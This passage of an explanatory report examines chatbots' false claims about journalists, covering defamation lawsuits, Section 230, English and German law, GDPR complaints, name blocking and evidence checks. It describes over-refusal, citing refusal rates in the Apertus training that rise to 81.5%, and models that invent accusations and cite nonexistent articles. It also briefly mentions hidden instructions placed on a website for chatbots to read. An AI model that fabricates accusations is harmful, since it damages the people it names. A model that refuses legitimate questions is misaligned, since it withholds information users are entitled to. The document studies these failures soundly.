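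If he is right, readers will see fewer false claims about journalists but may be more inclined to believe them. Suppose the share of answers with a false claim falls from one in 500 to one in 5,000, while the share of readers who believe such a claim rises from 40% to 80%. Out of a million answers, the number that mislead someone would fall from 800 to 160. Most reporters would be better off, but any reporter who was still the subject of a false claim would face readers with good reason to think the chatbot was usually right.

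## What defamation law offers a journalist

When a chatbot falsely accuses a reporter, she can sue the company that runs it for defamation, which means telling a third party something false that damages someone's reputation. By June 2026, people had filed nine defamation lawsuits over AI output in American courts, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026). One plaintiff has lost outright, another settled, and at least three cases are ongoing. No American court appears to have ordered an AI company to pay damages for a chatbot's false claim. In Germany, where a plaintiff can get a court order stopping a false statement without proving fault, courts have ruled against two AI companies.

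### What an American plaintiff has to prove

The rules vary between states, but a plaintiff generally has to prove that the statement reached someone else, that it made a false claim of fact, that the defendant was at fault and that harm resulted.

The first requirement is publication, which means that at least one person other than the plaintiff saw the statement. Reporters who type in their own names, as Martin Bernklau did, therefore have no claim based on that answer alone. The best evidence comes from another person who saw the answer and kept a dated screenshot. The company may have records of other readers, but a reporter can usually demand them only after the lawsuit reaches discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

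The chatbot's answer must also state or imply a fact. Under *Milkovich*, an accusation that implies facts evidence could disprove is not protected just because it is called an opinion, so a chatbot's "she is dishonest" could support a claim.

AI companies argue that reasonable readers do not take their products' answers as fact. Google told a federal judge in Illinois that its disclaimers keep readers from believing that AI Overviews, its search summaries, state facts, according to *Google: Disclaimers Mean Users Wouldn't Believe AI Overviews Convey Facts* (Mealey's, 2026). But people read the summaries because they are usually right, which gives them good reason to believe the next one. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* cites a test of 4,326 searches, done for The New York Times, in which AI Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. A lawyer writing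 for Inforrm, a British media-law blog, expects the companies' argument to become harder to make as users come to trust AI more.

A statement can contain small errors and still count as true. If a reporter's newspaper corrected four of her articles and a chatbot wrote that it had corrected five, she would probably lose, because the right number would have left readers with much the same impression. She would have a better case if a chatbot reported a complaint against her as a finding of misconduct. The two lawsuits that The Volokh Conspiracy added to its count in June similarly allege that AI summaries overstated the accusations in real documents, which is a common complaint against newspapers too.

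On matters of public concern, the plaintiff usually has to prove that the statement is false. A court transcript can make that easy, but if a chatbot falsely accuses a reporter of inventing a confidential source, the reporter might have to name the source to prove the accusation false.

Harm is easier to establish in some states than in others. Many states presume harm when a statement accuses someone of a crime or professional misconduct, which would cover an accusation that a reporter invents quotations. Tennessee requires evidence of actual injury, though humiliation or emotional distress can be enough. On matters of public concern, the U.S. Supreme Court allows presumed damages only if the plaintiff proves a high degree of fault.

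### How Mark Walters lost

*Walters v. OpenAI* began in 2023, when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving an American gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT warned him that it could not open his link, and the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. After further questions, it falsely told him that the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl found out within about 90 minutes that this was wrong and never published it.

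A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on American law professor Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasons at length.

The court first decided that the answer did not communicate "actual facts". It reasoned that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things and had just read several warnings, would have checked the answer before believing it. Riehl himself did not believe it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the standard allows the reader "time for reflection".

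Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make false statements. The court said this would make a developer liable for every error, however much care it took, and that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. It also held that he was a public figure and so had to prove actual malice. He had not challenged the testimony of OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to prevent such errors "industry-leading".

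The third ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. He could not get punitive damages because Georgia law required him to ask OpenAI for a retraction first, and he had never done so.

Each ground alone was enough to defeat him, so the ruling gives limited guidance about stronger cases. Goldman thought little could be learned from such a weak lawsuit, and warned that if disclaimers are always a defence, nobody can win a case of this kind. The ruling also comes from a trial court in one state, so judges elsewhere can reject its reasoning. A plaintiff could avoid much of that reasoning by finding a reader who believed the answer, asking for a retraction and hiring an expert.

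### Why fame makes a claim harder to win

How much fault a journalist has to prove depends on whether she is a public figure. A private person generally needs to show only negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A public figure must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with actual malice, meaning that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The U.S. Supreme Court created this rule for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended it to public figures.

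The Court's two main reasons for the difference are that public figures can usually answer a falsehood through the media and that most of them chose to enter public life. Both reasons fit a national columnist or a television presenter. Many other journalists count as limited-purpose public figures, who must prove actual malice only when the statement concerns a public controversy they have joined. The Georgia court put Walters in this group. By his own account, his radio programme drew 1.2 million listeners in each 15-minute segment.

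A court reporter at a regional newspaper is harder to classify as a public or private figure. Her name appears in print every week, but she reports on other people's disputes and may never have taken a public side in one. Her access to a newspaper also doesn't help her much against a chatbot, because she can't tell who read its answer. She could reasonably argue that she is a private figure, though a court might disagree if the false claim concerned her coverage of a famous trial.

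Actual malice depends on what the defendant knew and, despite its name, has little to do with spite. Recklessness generally requires that the defendant had serious doubts about the statement and published it anyway. A court can examine what a newspaper's writer and editor knew, but a chatbot's sentence usually reaches the user before anyone at the company has read it.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) explains that actual malice depends on whether the company, not its AI, knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. American courts also require the plaintiff to trace that state of mind to the people in the organisation who were responsible for the publication. When a chatbot makes a false claim about a journalist for the first time, there may be no one at the company with that state of mind.

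A plaintiff could try to prove that the company was reckless to release the chatbot at all. Walters made an argument like this, but the court found that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users ruled out actual malice. The argument might work better against a company that had skipped an obvious precaution, such as checking that an article exists before citing it as proof of a scandal.

### Telling the company

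*Large Libel Models?* (2023), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, argues that a journalist can supply the missing knowledge by telling the company about the false claim. If the company then learns that the claim is false and does nothing, though it could stop its system from repeating it, its later answers may meet the actual malice standard. For private figures, Volokh also considers suits alleging that a company designed its product negligently.

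This approach leaves a public figure without a remedy for what people read before the complaint. In the earlier illustration, a false insinuation reaches 40 readers a year. Suppose the journalist discovers it and complains after six months, and the company takes another month to fix it. About 20 people will have read it before her complaint and about three afterwards. Volokh's argument helps her only with those three, and only if the company was reckless to take a month.

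It is also unclear how specific the complaint has to be. A chatbot can stop making one false accusation and start making another, and a company that knows about the first does not necessarily know about the second. A careful complaint would give the exact words, the question that produced them, the date, and evidence that the words are false. It could also ask the company to stop the chatbot from producing close variations.

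James Keene's lawsuit against Google may test this argument. Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that AI Overviews allegedly made the false claim that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google's system may have confused him with the suspected serial killer his character befriends in prison in the series, much as Copilot confused Bernklau with the defendants in his articles.

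Keene says that he complained to Google in May 2025 and that the company apologised privately, blaming an unknown error by its AI. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of his lawsuit proceed, treating him as a limited-purpose public figure. In a complaint amended in October, Keene alleges that an AI Overview falsely described him in June 2026 as serving a life sentence, more than a year after he first complained to Google. He also alleges newer false statements, including one calling him a drug "kingpin". The repeated life-sentence claim fits Volokh's argument better than the newer statements do, because Google had already heard about it. These are allegations, and Google had not answered the amended complaint by mid-October.

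### Robby Starbuck's two lawsuits

Robby Starbuck, a journalist, filmmaker and activist, sued Meta in 2025 over its chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August, so no judge ruled on whether Meta was liable.

Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, alleging in his *Complaint* (Starbuck, 2025) that its AI products had given users false biographies of him for nearly two years. The Dhillon Law Group, which represents him, says in *Podcaster and Filmmaker Robby Starbuck Sues Google* (2025) that Google's AI invented news sources and links to nonexistent articles to support false accusations of serious crimes.

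On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The lawsuit concerns 22 answers given between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Google argued that Starbuck had not alleged enough facts about publication, actual malice and damages. It did not contend that any of the answers was true.

A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. In Delaware, the judge then decides only whether the plaintiff could possibly win, while federal courts require a plausible claim. A court with a stricter standard might have dismissed the same complaint, so the ruling is little indication of whether Starbuck will win.

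To show publication, Starbuck described two people who had approached him about false claims they got from Google's AI, and one of them appeared to believe the claims. Adams accepted this without their names, although Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that Starbuck would probably have to identify them later. She also pointed out that Delaware law, unlike the Georgia court, does not require the reader to have believed the statement. She would not consider Google's disclaimers yet, because the record did not show which users had seen them or how they were worded.

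Starbuck alleged that he feared an attack on his family and had received death threats. Adams held that emotional distress was enough to plead damages under Tennessee law, which Google wanted her to apply. A journalist in Bernklau's position could make a similar argument, since Copilot gave his real home address along with false accusations against him.

Adams found several possible signs of actual malice, including two written complaints that Starbuck had sent to Google's legal department, on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 answers. Neither side gave Adams the letters, so she did not know which false claims they mentioned. She held that the letters might have covered the same claims as the answers and reached the people responsible for the AI's answers. Starbuck will eventually have to prove that they did both.

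She also thought the alleged invention of sources helped his case, because courts have long accepted fabrication as evidence of actual malice. That inference makes sense for a human writer, who knows when a source is imaginary, but it is weaker for a language model, which can cite an imaginary article without anyone at the company knowing.

Starbuck cites the chatbot's own responses as evidence. He says they acknowledged a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and stated that the chatbot had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he wanted the court to believe the chatbot about this after calling it unreliable about everything else. Adams replied that, without evidence, she could not rule out that the AI understood its own design and had described it accurately.

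That ruling was about what is possible, and the confession is very weak proof. Pressing a chatbot about bias makes such an answer more likely, whether or not it is true. Chatbots don't ordinarily have access to their developers' private intentions, so this one could easily have produced the same confession even if nobody had engineered anything. The number of users is easier to check, because Google can search its records for the answers. Internal emails about Starbuck's complaints would be much better evidence of what Google's staff knew.

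### A private company with lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer in Minnesota, avoids several of these difficulties in its lawsuit against Google. The company alleges that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that the overview cited sources containing no such information. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the company's case considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River appears to be a private figure with evidence of financial losses.

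According to the complaint, one customer mentioned Google's false claims and cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that they were untrue. Such a customer provides evidence of publication, belief and damage. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google will presumably dispute how much of that it caused.

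Few journalists could produce evidence like this, because they rarely learn of the stories and commissions they lose. A freelancer who received an email withdrawing a commission because of a chatbot's answer would come closest.

The court has not yet decided whether Google defamed the company. Google tried to move the lawsuit from state to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline, acting 87 days after it received a letter stating the company's losses. A federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court in January 2026. As of early December, there appear to be no reports of a trial or a later ruling.

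### Whether Section 230 protects chatbots

Section 230, part of a 1996 law, gives American internet companies a powerful defence against many defamation claims. It provides that an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation against a reporter on a forum, the reporter can sue the user but generally not the forum. It also protects Google when its ordinary search results link to the post.

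Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) describes years of legal argument about platforms that use algorithms to choose which posts people see. Chatbots raise the different question of who provided a sentence that a model wrote. An AI company could argue that its model only remixes what other people put on the web. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, responds that this defence should fail when the false claim did not exist before the chatbot produced it. It adds Volokh's point that human speech also rearranges existing words.

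The answer is convincing for inventions such as the four hostile reviews of Peter Hasson's book, because no one else wrote them. The defence is stronger when a chatbot accurately quotes a forum post, because someone else wrote the words. A paraphrase falls between the two. If the post complains about one article and the chatbot writes that the reporter "regularly" makes errors, the exaggeration comes from the chatbot.

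In a post republished by Spill, Volokh says he believes Google could be liable for its AI's text even though it would not be for ordinary search results. Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 might not cover AI-generated content, but his remark is not binding. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, and the court in *Walters* decided the case on other grounds. Whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text therefore remains an open question, although the better argument seems to be that it does not protect what a model makes up.

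### England and Germany

English law is in some ways more favourable to a journalist. She does not have to prove actual malice, and the defendant has to prove that a damaging statement of fact is true. But under the Defamation Act 2013, she must show that the statement has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to her reputation. Inforrm's article concludes that someone in Walters's position would struggle to show this, because the only person who read the claim did not believe it. The article also says it is unsettled whether the company behind a chatbot is the publisher of its answers.

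The same Act contains a defence of honest opinion. The statement must be an opinion and must indicate, at least in general terms, what it is based on. It must also be an opinion that an honest person could have held on the facts that existed at the time. The defence fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion.

A chatbot's bare remark that a reporter "is unreliable" gives no basis, so the company could not easily use the defence of honest opinion. Even if the chatbot listed three real articles as its reasons, it would be unclear whose opinion the remark was, because probably nobody at the company has read them. A court might decide that the company held no opinion about the reporter, which would defeat the defence, or it might adapt a rule that Parliament wrote with human authors in mind.

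German law gives a journalist a more direct remedy, a court order prohibiting a false statement of fact that violates her personality rights. To get the order, she does not need to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or was careless, though she would generally need to prove fault to get damages. The difficulty of finding a state of mind behind a chatbot's answer therefore matters much less if she only wants the false claim to stop.

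In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot, Grok, falsely claimed in a public post on X that taxpayers' money funded Campact, a German campaign group. The court held xAI responsible for the post and prohibited it from repeating the claim.

A Munich court reached a similar result in 2026 about Google's AI Overviews, which had falsely linked two local publishing companies to scams. The false summary appeared when someone searched for the companies and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam" (UTS, 2026). PPC Land reports that, by the court's account, a search on 10 February returned much the same text after the companies had sent Google a formal warning.

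The Munich court called the summaries Google's "own statements" because they combined material from several pages into claims, some of which appeared in none of those pages. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a false statement does not normally become lawful just because readers could disprove it with further research. This is almost the opposite of the Georgia court's view, although the Munich readers had no warning as pointed as the ones Riehl received.

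Both German orders are preliminary and concern organisations, not individual journalists. Google has also contested the Munich decision, as So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Even so, the orders suggest that a civil claim is a better route than Bernklau's failed criminal complaint, because a civil court can order a company to stop publishing false accusations whether a person or a machine wrote them.

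### The free-speech objection

Critics of liability worry that it would suppress truthful answers along with false ones. American law tolerates some false statements because a speaker who fears ruinous damages may avoid controversial subjects. AI companies have little reason to defend one disputed sentence among billions, and blocking everything about the person, true or false, would be cheaper. Bernklau says Copilot and ChatGPT did this with him.

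Making AI companies liable once they receive a complaint could also help the people journalists investigate. A minister could write to an AI company claiming that a newspaper's accurate report is false, and the company might remove every mention of the report from its answers without checking. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with Volokh, considers the further risk that a wave of lawsuits would impose heavy costs on AI companies.

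Defamation law already limits liability to false statements and, in the United States, to defendants who were at fault. A company that accurately reports a press regulator's ruling and links to it has a strong defence, even if the journalist dislikes the ruling. JetStream Security describes the Munich court's concern that victims would be powerless if they could not sue the company behind an AI summary. They cannot sue the websites the summary cites, because those websites never made the false claim.

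A writer for AEI, an American think tank, argues that the *Walters* ruling encourages companies to disclose their products' faults. Disclosure is useful if a chatbot warns the user that it could not open a particular document. But a general notice that AI makes mistakes costs the company nothing, so treating it as a complete defence would remove most of the pressure to prevent errors.

The case for liability is strong when a chatbot cites an article that does not exist and the company has received a specific complaint. An employee could check the citation in minutes, and removing the claim would deprive nobody of true information. The case is weaker when a journalist and a minister disagree about what happened at a private meeting, because the company can't easily find out who is right and will be tempted to delete both accounts. Journalists also have reason to be cautious, because the actual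 malice rule protects their reporting from lawsuits by powerful people, and a court that relaxed it for chatbots might later relax it for newspapers.

### Three sentences about one reporter

Suppose a chatbot writes three sentences about a court reporter at a regional newspaper, with no evidence for any of them. A man with a document to leak reads them, gives the document to someone else and later tells the reporter why.

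The first sentence, "She made up a quotation in a trial report," is false, and the court transcript proves it. In the United States, she can show that someone read it, that it makes a factual claim about her professional conduct, and that she lost a story, though the story's monetary value would be hard to establish. If the court treats her as a private figure, she needs evidence, probably from an expert, that the company was careless. If she is a public figure, she will probably lose unless the company already knew about the false claim and failed to act. An English court might find serious harm even with one reader, since the accusation is grave and the reader was a potential source. In Germany, she would have a good chance of getting a court order prohibiting the sentence.

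The chatbot's second sentence is "She has faced questions over sourcing." If anyone ever asked about her sources, the sentence is literally true, and she has to persuade an American court that it implies actual faults. Some American courts also require signs that the author intended or endorsed the damaging implication, a test that is awkward to apply when there is no human author. An English judge would first decide what the sentence means. If it means that there are reasonable grounds to suspect her of poor sourcing, the company would have to prove that such grounds exist. German courts generally act against an unstated accusation only if readers can hardly avoid inferring it from the text, and this sentence may be too vague for that.

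The third sentence, "She is a disgrace to journalism", is a bare insult. An American court would almost certainly reject a claim over it, because no evidence could prove it true or false. In England she would have trouble showing that such a vague insult, by itself, caused serious harm. German law restricts abuse that serves only to demean a person, but it gives wide protection to harsh opinions about someone's work, so she would probably lose there too. The insult might still have influenced the man with the document.

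## Correction, deletion and changes to the systems

A court reporter who can't win a defamation case, or can't afford one, can still ask an AI company to correct or delete a false claim about her. Companies can also change how their chatbots answer questions about people, which could protect reporters who never learn of false claims about them. An ideal remedy would stop a false claim, keep it from returning and leave true information about the reporter available, but no existing remedy reliably does all three.

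### Data-protection rights and the Holmen complaint

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep this data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. A person can demand correction (legally termed "rectification") and, in some circumstances, erasure. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

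A reporter who uses these rights does not have to prove actual malice or serious harm to her reputation. Binns and Edwards think these rights may protect people better than libel law, which concentrates on damages and does less to prevent the next false claim. They count more than 120 jurisdictions outside Europe with data-protection laws.

The best-known test of the GDPR rights concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. According to a complaint by the Vienna-based privacy group noyb (2025), Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third. The answer also correctly gave his home town and number of sons. When he complained to OpenAI, the company sent a standard reply.

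In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's data-protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model, and suggested a fine. It argued that by warning users that answers about people may be wrong, OpenAI had effectively admitted that its model cannot meet the accuracy requirement. OpenAI could respond that the GDPR requires reasonable steps, not perfection. But a warning does not correct the false output, and a standard reply does not seem a reasonable step when a man has been falsely accused of killing his children.

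Twenty months later, there was still no decision. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had taken over as lead authority by June 2025, and noyb still lists the case as pending. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* describes an earlier complaint about ChatGPT's inaccuracy, which went from Austria's regulator to the DPC and was also pending after 19 months. These delays are too long for a reporter who is applying for jobs this year.

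The DPC may first have to decide whether an invented statement counts as personal data. Jansen and Per Meyerdierks argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. If a user asks for a short story in which a named reporter robs a bank, few readers will take the robbery as information about her. ChatGPT's answer about Holmen looked like a biography, so his case is stronger.

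The accuracy requirement is also easier to apply to some claims about journalists than to others. A regulator can establish whether a court convicted a reporter, but a judgement such as "her work is weak" has no accurate version that could replace it.

### Why a company can't simply edit the model

A newspaper can correct a birthday in its staff database by changing one entry. A language model has no such entry, because every training document slightly changes many of the same weights. In simplified form, training step k changes the weights w like this:

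wₖ = wₖ₋₁ − η × gₖ(wₖ₋₁)

Here η is the size of the step, and gₖ is the change computed from document k and the weights at that moment. A developer can't remove document 500 just by reversing its change, because that change affected every later step. Exact removal would mean training the model again without the document.

OpenAI gave four Canadian privacy regulators much the same explanation, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). Invented claims pose a further problem. Holmen was never convicted, so there was presumably no document about a conviction to remove. Deleting accurate pages about a person might even make invention more likely, if the model still recognised the name but had fewer facts about the person.

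The Canadian regulators investigated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired, and found that people had no adequate way to correct or delete information about themselves. According to the full report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, OpenAI first verifies that the information belongs to the person making the request, then checks whether the model produces the claim, and then considers the case individually. The table lists the methods OpenAI described. Its assessments are inferences from how each method works.

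| Method | Does it stop the claim? | Does it last? | What true information does it suppress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model further on a correction | Perhaps, though other wordings of the question may still produce it | Until a new model replaces this one | Probably little |
| Blocking the person's name | Yes, in products that use the filter | While the filter is on | Everything about that person and anyone with the same name |
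| Blocking one detail about the person | Yes, if the filter recognises the wording | While the filter is on | True statements about the same detail, such as a denial |
| Prompting a web search when someone asks about the person | Often, if reliable pages exist | While those pages rank well | Little |
| Filtering the person's data out of future training | Not in the current model | Only if every later training run repeats it | Part of the person's real record |

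The regulators accepted that OpenAI may find it almost impossible to guarantee that a false claim will never reappear. They also accepted the newer methods, including the web search and the blocking of single details, as adequate under Canada's federal law. Those conclusions rely heavily on OpenAI's own account.

A promise about future training can be enough to close a complaint. In a settlement published by the DPC (2026), a company told a complainant that it would filter their verified personal data out of future training runs. The complainant raised no further objection, so the DPC treated the matter as resolved. If a current model were producing a false claim about a reporter, filtering future training data would not correct it.

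OpenAI also does nothing if it cannot link the information to the person asking, which is often difficult when many people share a name. A reporter may be easier to identify, since her newspaper's website probably lists her work email beside her articles.

A regional court reporter may also be worse off than a famous columnist. OpenAI developed the single-detail block for public figures, and it generally counts someone as a public figure if they have a significant online presence, such as a Wikipedia page. The reporter may not qualify. If OpenAI applies the distinction strictly, it might block her whole name, but block only the false statement about the columnist.

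### Names that ended the conversation

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT gave an error message and ended the chat if certain names, such as "David Mayer" or "Jonathan Turley", appeared anywhere in a prompt, according to the technology news site 404 Media. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left had the same result.

TechSpot reported that ChatGPT had linked Turley, an American law professor, to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened and had cited a nonexistent Washington Post article. Turley said that he had never threatened to sue OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. The other names on a list published by Willison (2024) were Brian Hood, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Willison noted that many people on the list had complained that ChatGPT defamed them.

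The block stopped ChatGPT from repeating the accusation against Turley, but it did not change the model. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) describes ChatGPT as a stack of models and content filters. Willison pointed out that the names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models, so another company's app could still have made the false claim.

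The block also affected people who had never complained. Many people are named David Mayer, and OpenAI did not explain which one prompted the block. One candidate is a theatre historian who had been confused on terrorist watch lists with a militant who used the same name, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. OpenAI soon lifted the block on Mayer's name, again without a clear explanation. Mind Matters noted that a longtime reporter at the business channel CNBC is named David Faber, but it is unclear whether the block on that name was related to him.

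A name block is especially harmful to a journalist because her name is on everything she publishes. A user who pasted in one of her articles and asked for a summary would presumably have got an error message when the filter reached the byline. Martin Bernklau likewise found that a block hid his real work.

### Evidence for each criticism

A better remedy would be for chatbots to criticise people only when they have evidence. If a search for a court reporter returns only her own articles, a chatbot can describe what she covers and add that it found no reliable assessment of her work. If it finds criticism, it should identify the critic, quote the relevant words and link to the page.

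Software can check much of this before the user sees the answer. For each sentence that criticises a journalist, it can open the cited page, drop the sentence if the page does not exist, and search the page for the quoted words. A person or a program must then judge whether the passage supports the sentence, which is harder because a page may contain the right words but attribute them to somebody else.

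Suppose that 60 of 100 critical sentences are supported and 40 are not. Of those 40, 25 cite pages that do not exist and 15 cite real pages that don't support them. The first check removes the 25. If the final check catches 80% of the other 15, three unsupported sentences remain. But the software might also drop six supported sentences because it can't open pages behind a paywall. The unsupported share would then fall from 40% to about 5% (3 out of 57), and a tenth of the supported sentences would be lost.

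These invented figures are based on the assumption that the cited pages are reliable. The fictional company website that ProPublica investigated would have passed every check, because it existed and contained the false claims.

Opening the page is a more reliable check than asking the chatbot to confirm its own answer. In the Canadian regulators' tests of the older models, ChatGPT wrongly linked an academic to a research project, then confidently repeated the mistake when asked to confirm it.

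Web search seems to reduce hallucinations. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, OpenAI tested GPT-5-Thinking, a 2025 model, on short biographies of notable people and reported a hallucination rate of 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. The model might do worse on less prominent people, such as regional reporters.

A chatbot should also check the assumptions in a question before answering it. Suppose a user asks, "Why does nobody trust Tamsin Orrowby?" Orrowby is an imaginary court reporter at an imaginary newspaper, the Eastmere Courier. An unsupported answer might be:

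> Tamsin Orrowby is a court reporter whose work has been criticized for weak sourcing. Questions about her accuracy have also led some readers to doubt her reporting.

If a search had found one complaint, a better answer would be:

> A web search found no evidence that readers generally distrust Tamsin Orrowby, who covers the courts for the Eastmere Courier (link to her staff page). The only published complaint it found was from Piers Galloway, a councillor, who wrote in March 2025 that her report of his speeding case was "one-sided" (link to his post). The Courier corrected his age in the article but stood by the rest (link to the correction). Her author page lists about 3,000 articles. The search may have missed complaints that are not online.

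The second answer begins by correcting the question's assumption. It attributes Galloway's opinion to him and identifies him as the subject of the article, so readers can take his interest into account. It also includes the newspaper's response and how much Orrowby has published, which makes readers less likely to mistake one complaint for a pattern. If the search had found no complaint, the answer should have ended after the first sentence, perhaps with an offer to help the user check a particular article.

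The better answer is longer and may not satisfy a user who wanted a quick verdict. It also takes more computing, because the software has to open several pages. A company could limit the extra computing by running the checks only when an answer criticises a named person.

### What developers' rules cover

Some companies publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to safeguarding people's privacy in their interactions with AI. OpenAI also told the Canadian regulators that it had trained the older models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if that information was on the open web.

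Privacy rules of this kind could keep a chatbot from giving out a reporter's home address. They are less useful against insinuations about her published articles, which are not private. xAI's instructions for Grok are more relevant to journalism, but mostly concern how far to trust the media. The instruction not to base answers on Elon Musk's beliefs could protect a reporter he has attacked, if Grok follows it.

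Models do not apply written rules reliably. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models conversations and sets of safety rules, and asked which rules each conversation had broken. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the rules that had been broken in 54.0% of cases when no rule depended on another. This fell to 35.3% when some rules depended on others, and to 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the rules in unfamiliar, fictional terms.

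An exact match is a strict standard. A model that judged each of 20 independent rules correctly 97% of the time would get all 20 right in only about 54% of cases (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). The test measured whether models could spot violations in finished conversations, not whether they could follow rules while writing. But GPT-5.5 did worse on rules with exceptions, and rules about journalists would need them. A rule against repeating accusations, for example, would need an exception for a press regulator's findings.

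### The Apertus tests

Few developers describe how they test for false claims about individuals. One exception is *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which covers a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. It describes manual tests that staff ran before releasing the latest version. The tests simulated a user who looks up a real private person and receives information that is partly wrong and damaging.

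In one test, the staff used a two-stage prompt that assumed the person had been involved in a fictitious lawsuit. In another, they checked whether the model would produce a description accurate enough to identify the person but wrong about their life, much like ChatGPT's answer about Holmen. They ran the tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian, written in Cyrillic, because the model had relatively little training text in it.

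The model rejected the false lawsuit almost every time in the first four languages, but not in Serbian. In the biography test, results varied a lot between languages and names, but the model refused in the vast majority of cases. When it did answer, it added warnings or described someone readers could not reasonably connect with a real person. Xu and colleagues give no percentages for either test and don't say how many names they tried, so readers can't tell how often the model failed in Serbian.

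The Serbian result matters for journalists who work in smaller languages, because a company could fix a fault in English and leave it in theirs. But the tests did not cover journalists. Refusing is nearly always a good answer when a stranger asks about a private person, so a model could pass by refusing every question. Readers have good reason to ask about a court reporter's published work, and her name appears beside real crimes and complaints. A test for journalists would have to check whether a model can describe a journalist's work, report genuine criticism and leave out everything else. It would also need to include vague insinuations.

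### When a chatbot is too cautious

A chatbot that never criticises journalists would also fail its users. Suppose a press regulator has found that a reporter invented an interview. Someone deciding whether to trust her latest story needs to know that, and so does the person she falsely quoted. A chatbot that answers only "I can't comment on individuals" protects her from a true and well-documented criticism and makes her look the same as a colleague with a clean record.

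Training that makes a model more careful can make it refuse too often. Xu and colleagues measured this with prompts that sound harmful but are mostly harmless. After the first stage of training on example answers, the larger Apertus model refused 2.9% of them. Its refusal rate rose to 24.7% after a stage of reinforcement learning and to 67.6% after training on preferred answers. The smaller model's rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5% by the end of its training.

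A model should refuse some of those prompts, so Xu and colleagues consider only the trend meaningful. The prompts were not about journalists, but the trend suggests that training a model to avoid false accusations could also make it refuse to report real misconduct.

In 2024, Gemini declined to discuss controversies involving Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump but invented some about Matt Taibbi. A fairer rule would apply the same standard of evidence to all three. A chatbot could then report a court's finding against a politician and decline to speculate about a journalist.

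### What journalists and newsrooms can do

A reporter who finds a false claim should save the whole conversation, including her questions, and note the date, the product and whether it searched the web. A screenshot of only the worst sentence leaves out the questions that may have led to it. She should then ask the question again, neutrally worded, in a new conversation to see whether the claim appears without a leading question.

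She can then send the company a dated complaint, which may also help in a later lawsuit. OpenAI asks for links to the chats and to any pages they cite, along with enough detail to show the error.

Newsrooms can give chatbots better material to find. A staff page could list a reporter's beat, previous jobs and prizes in text that anyone can read, unlike the hidden instructions on Kevin Roose's website. If a complaint against a reporter has failed, her newspaper could publish the outcome and state it in the first paragraph, in case a chatbot reads only the start. A complete, searchable archive would also help her prove that an article a chatbot has cited never existed.

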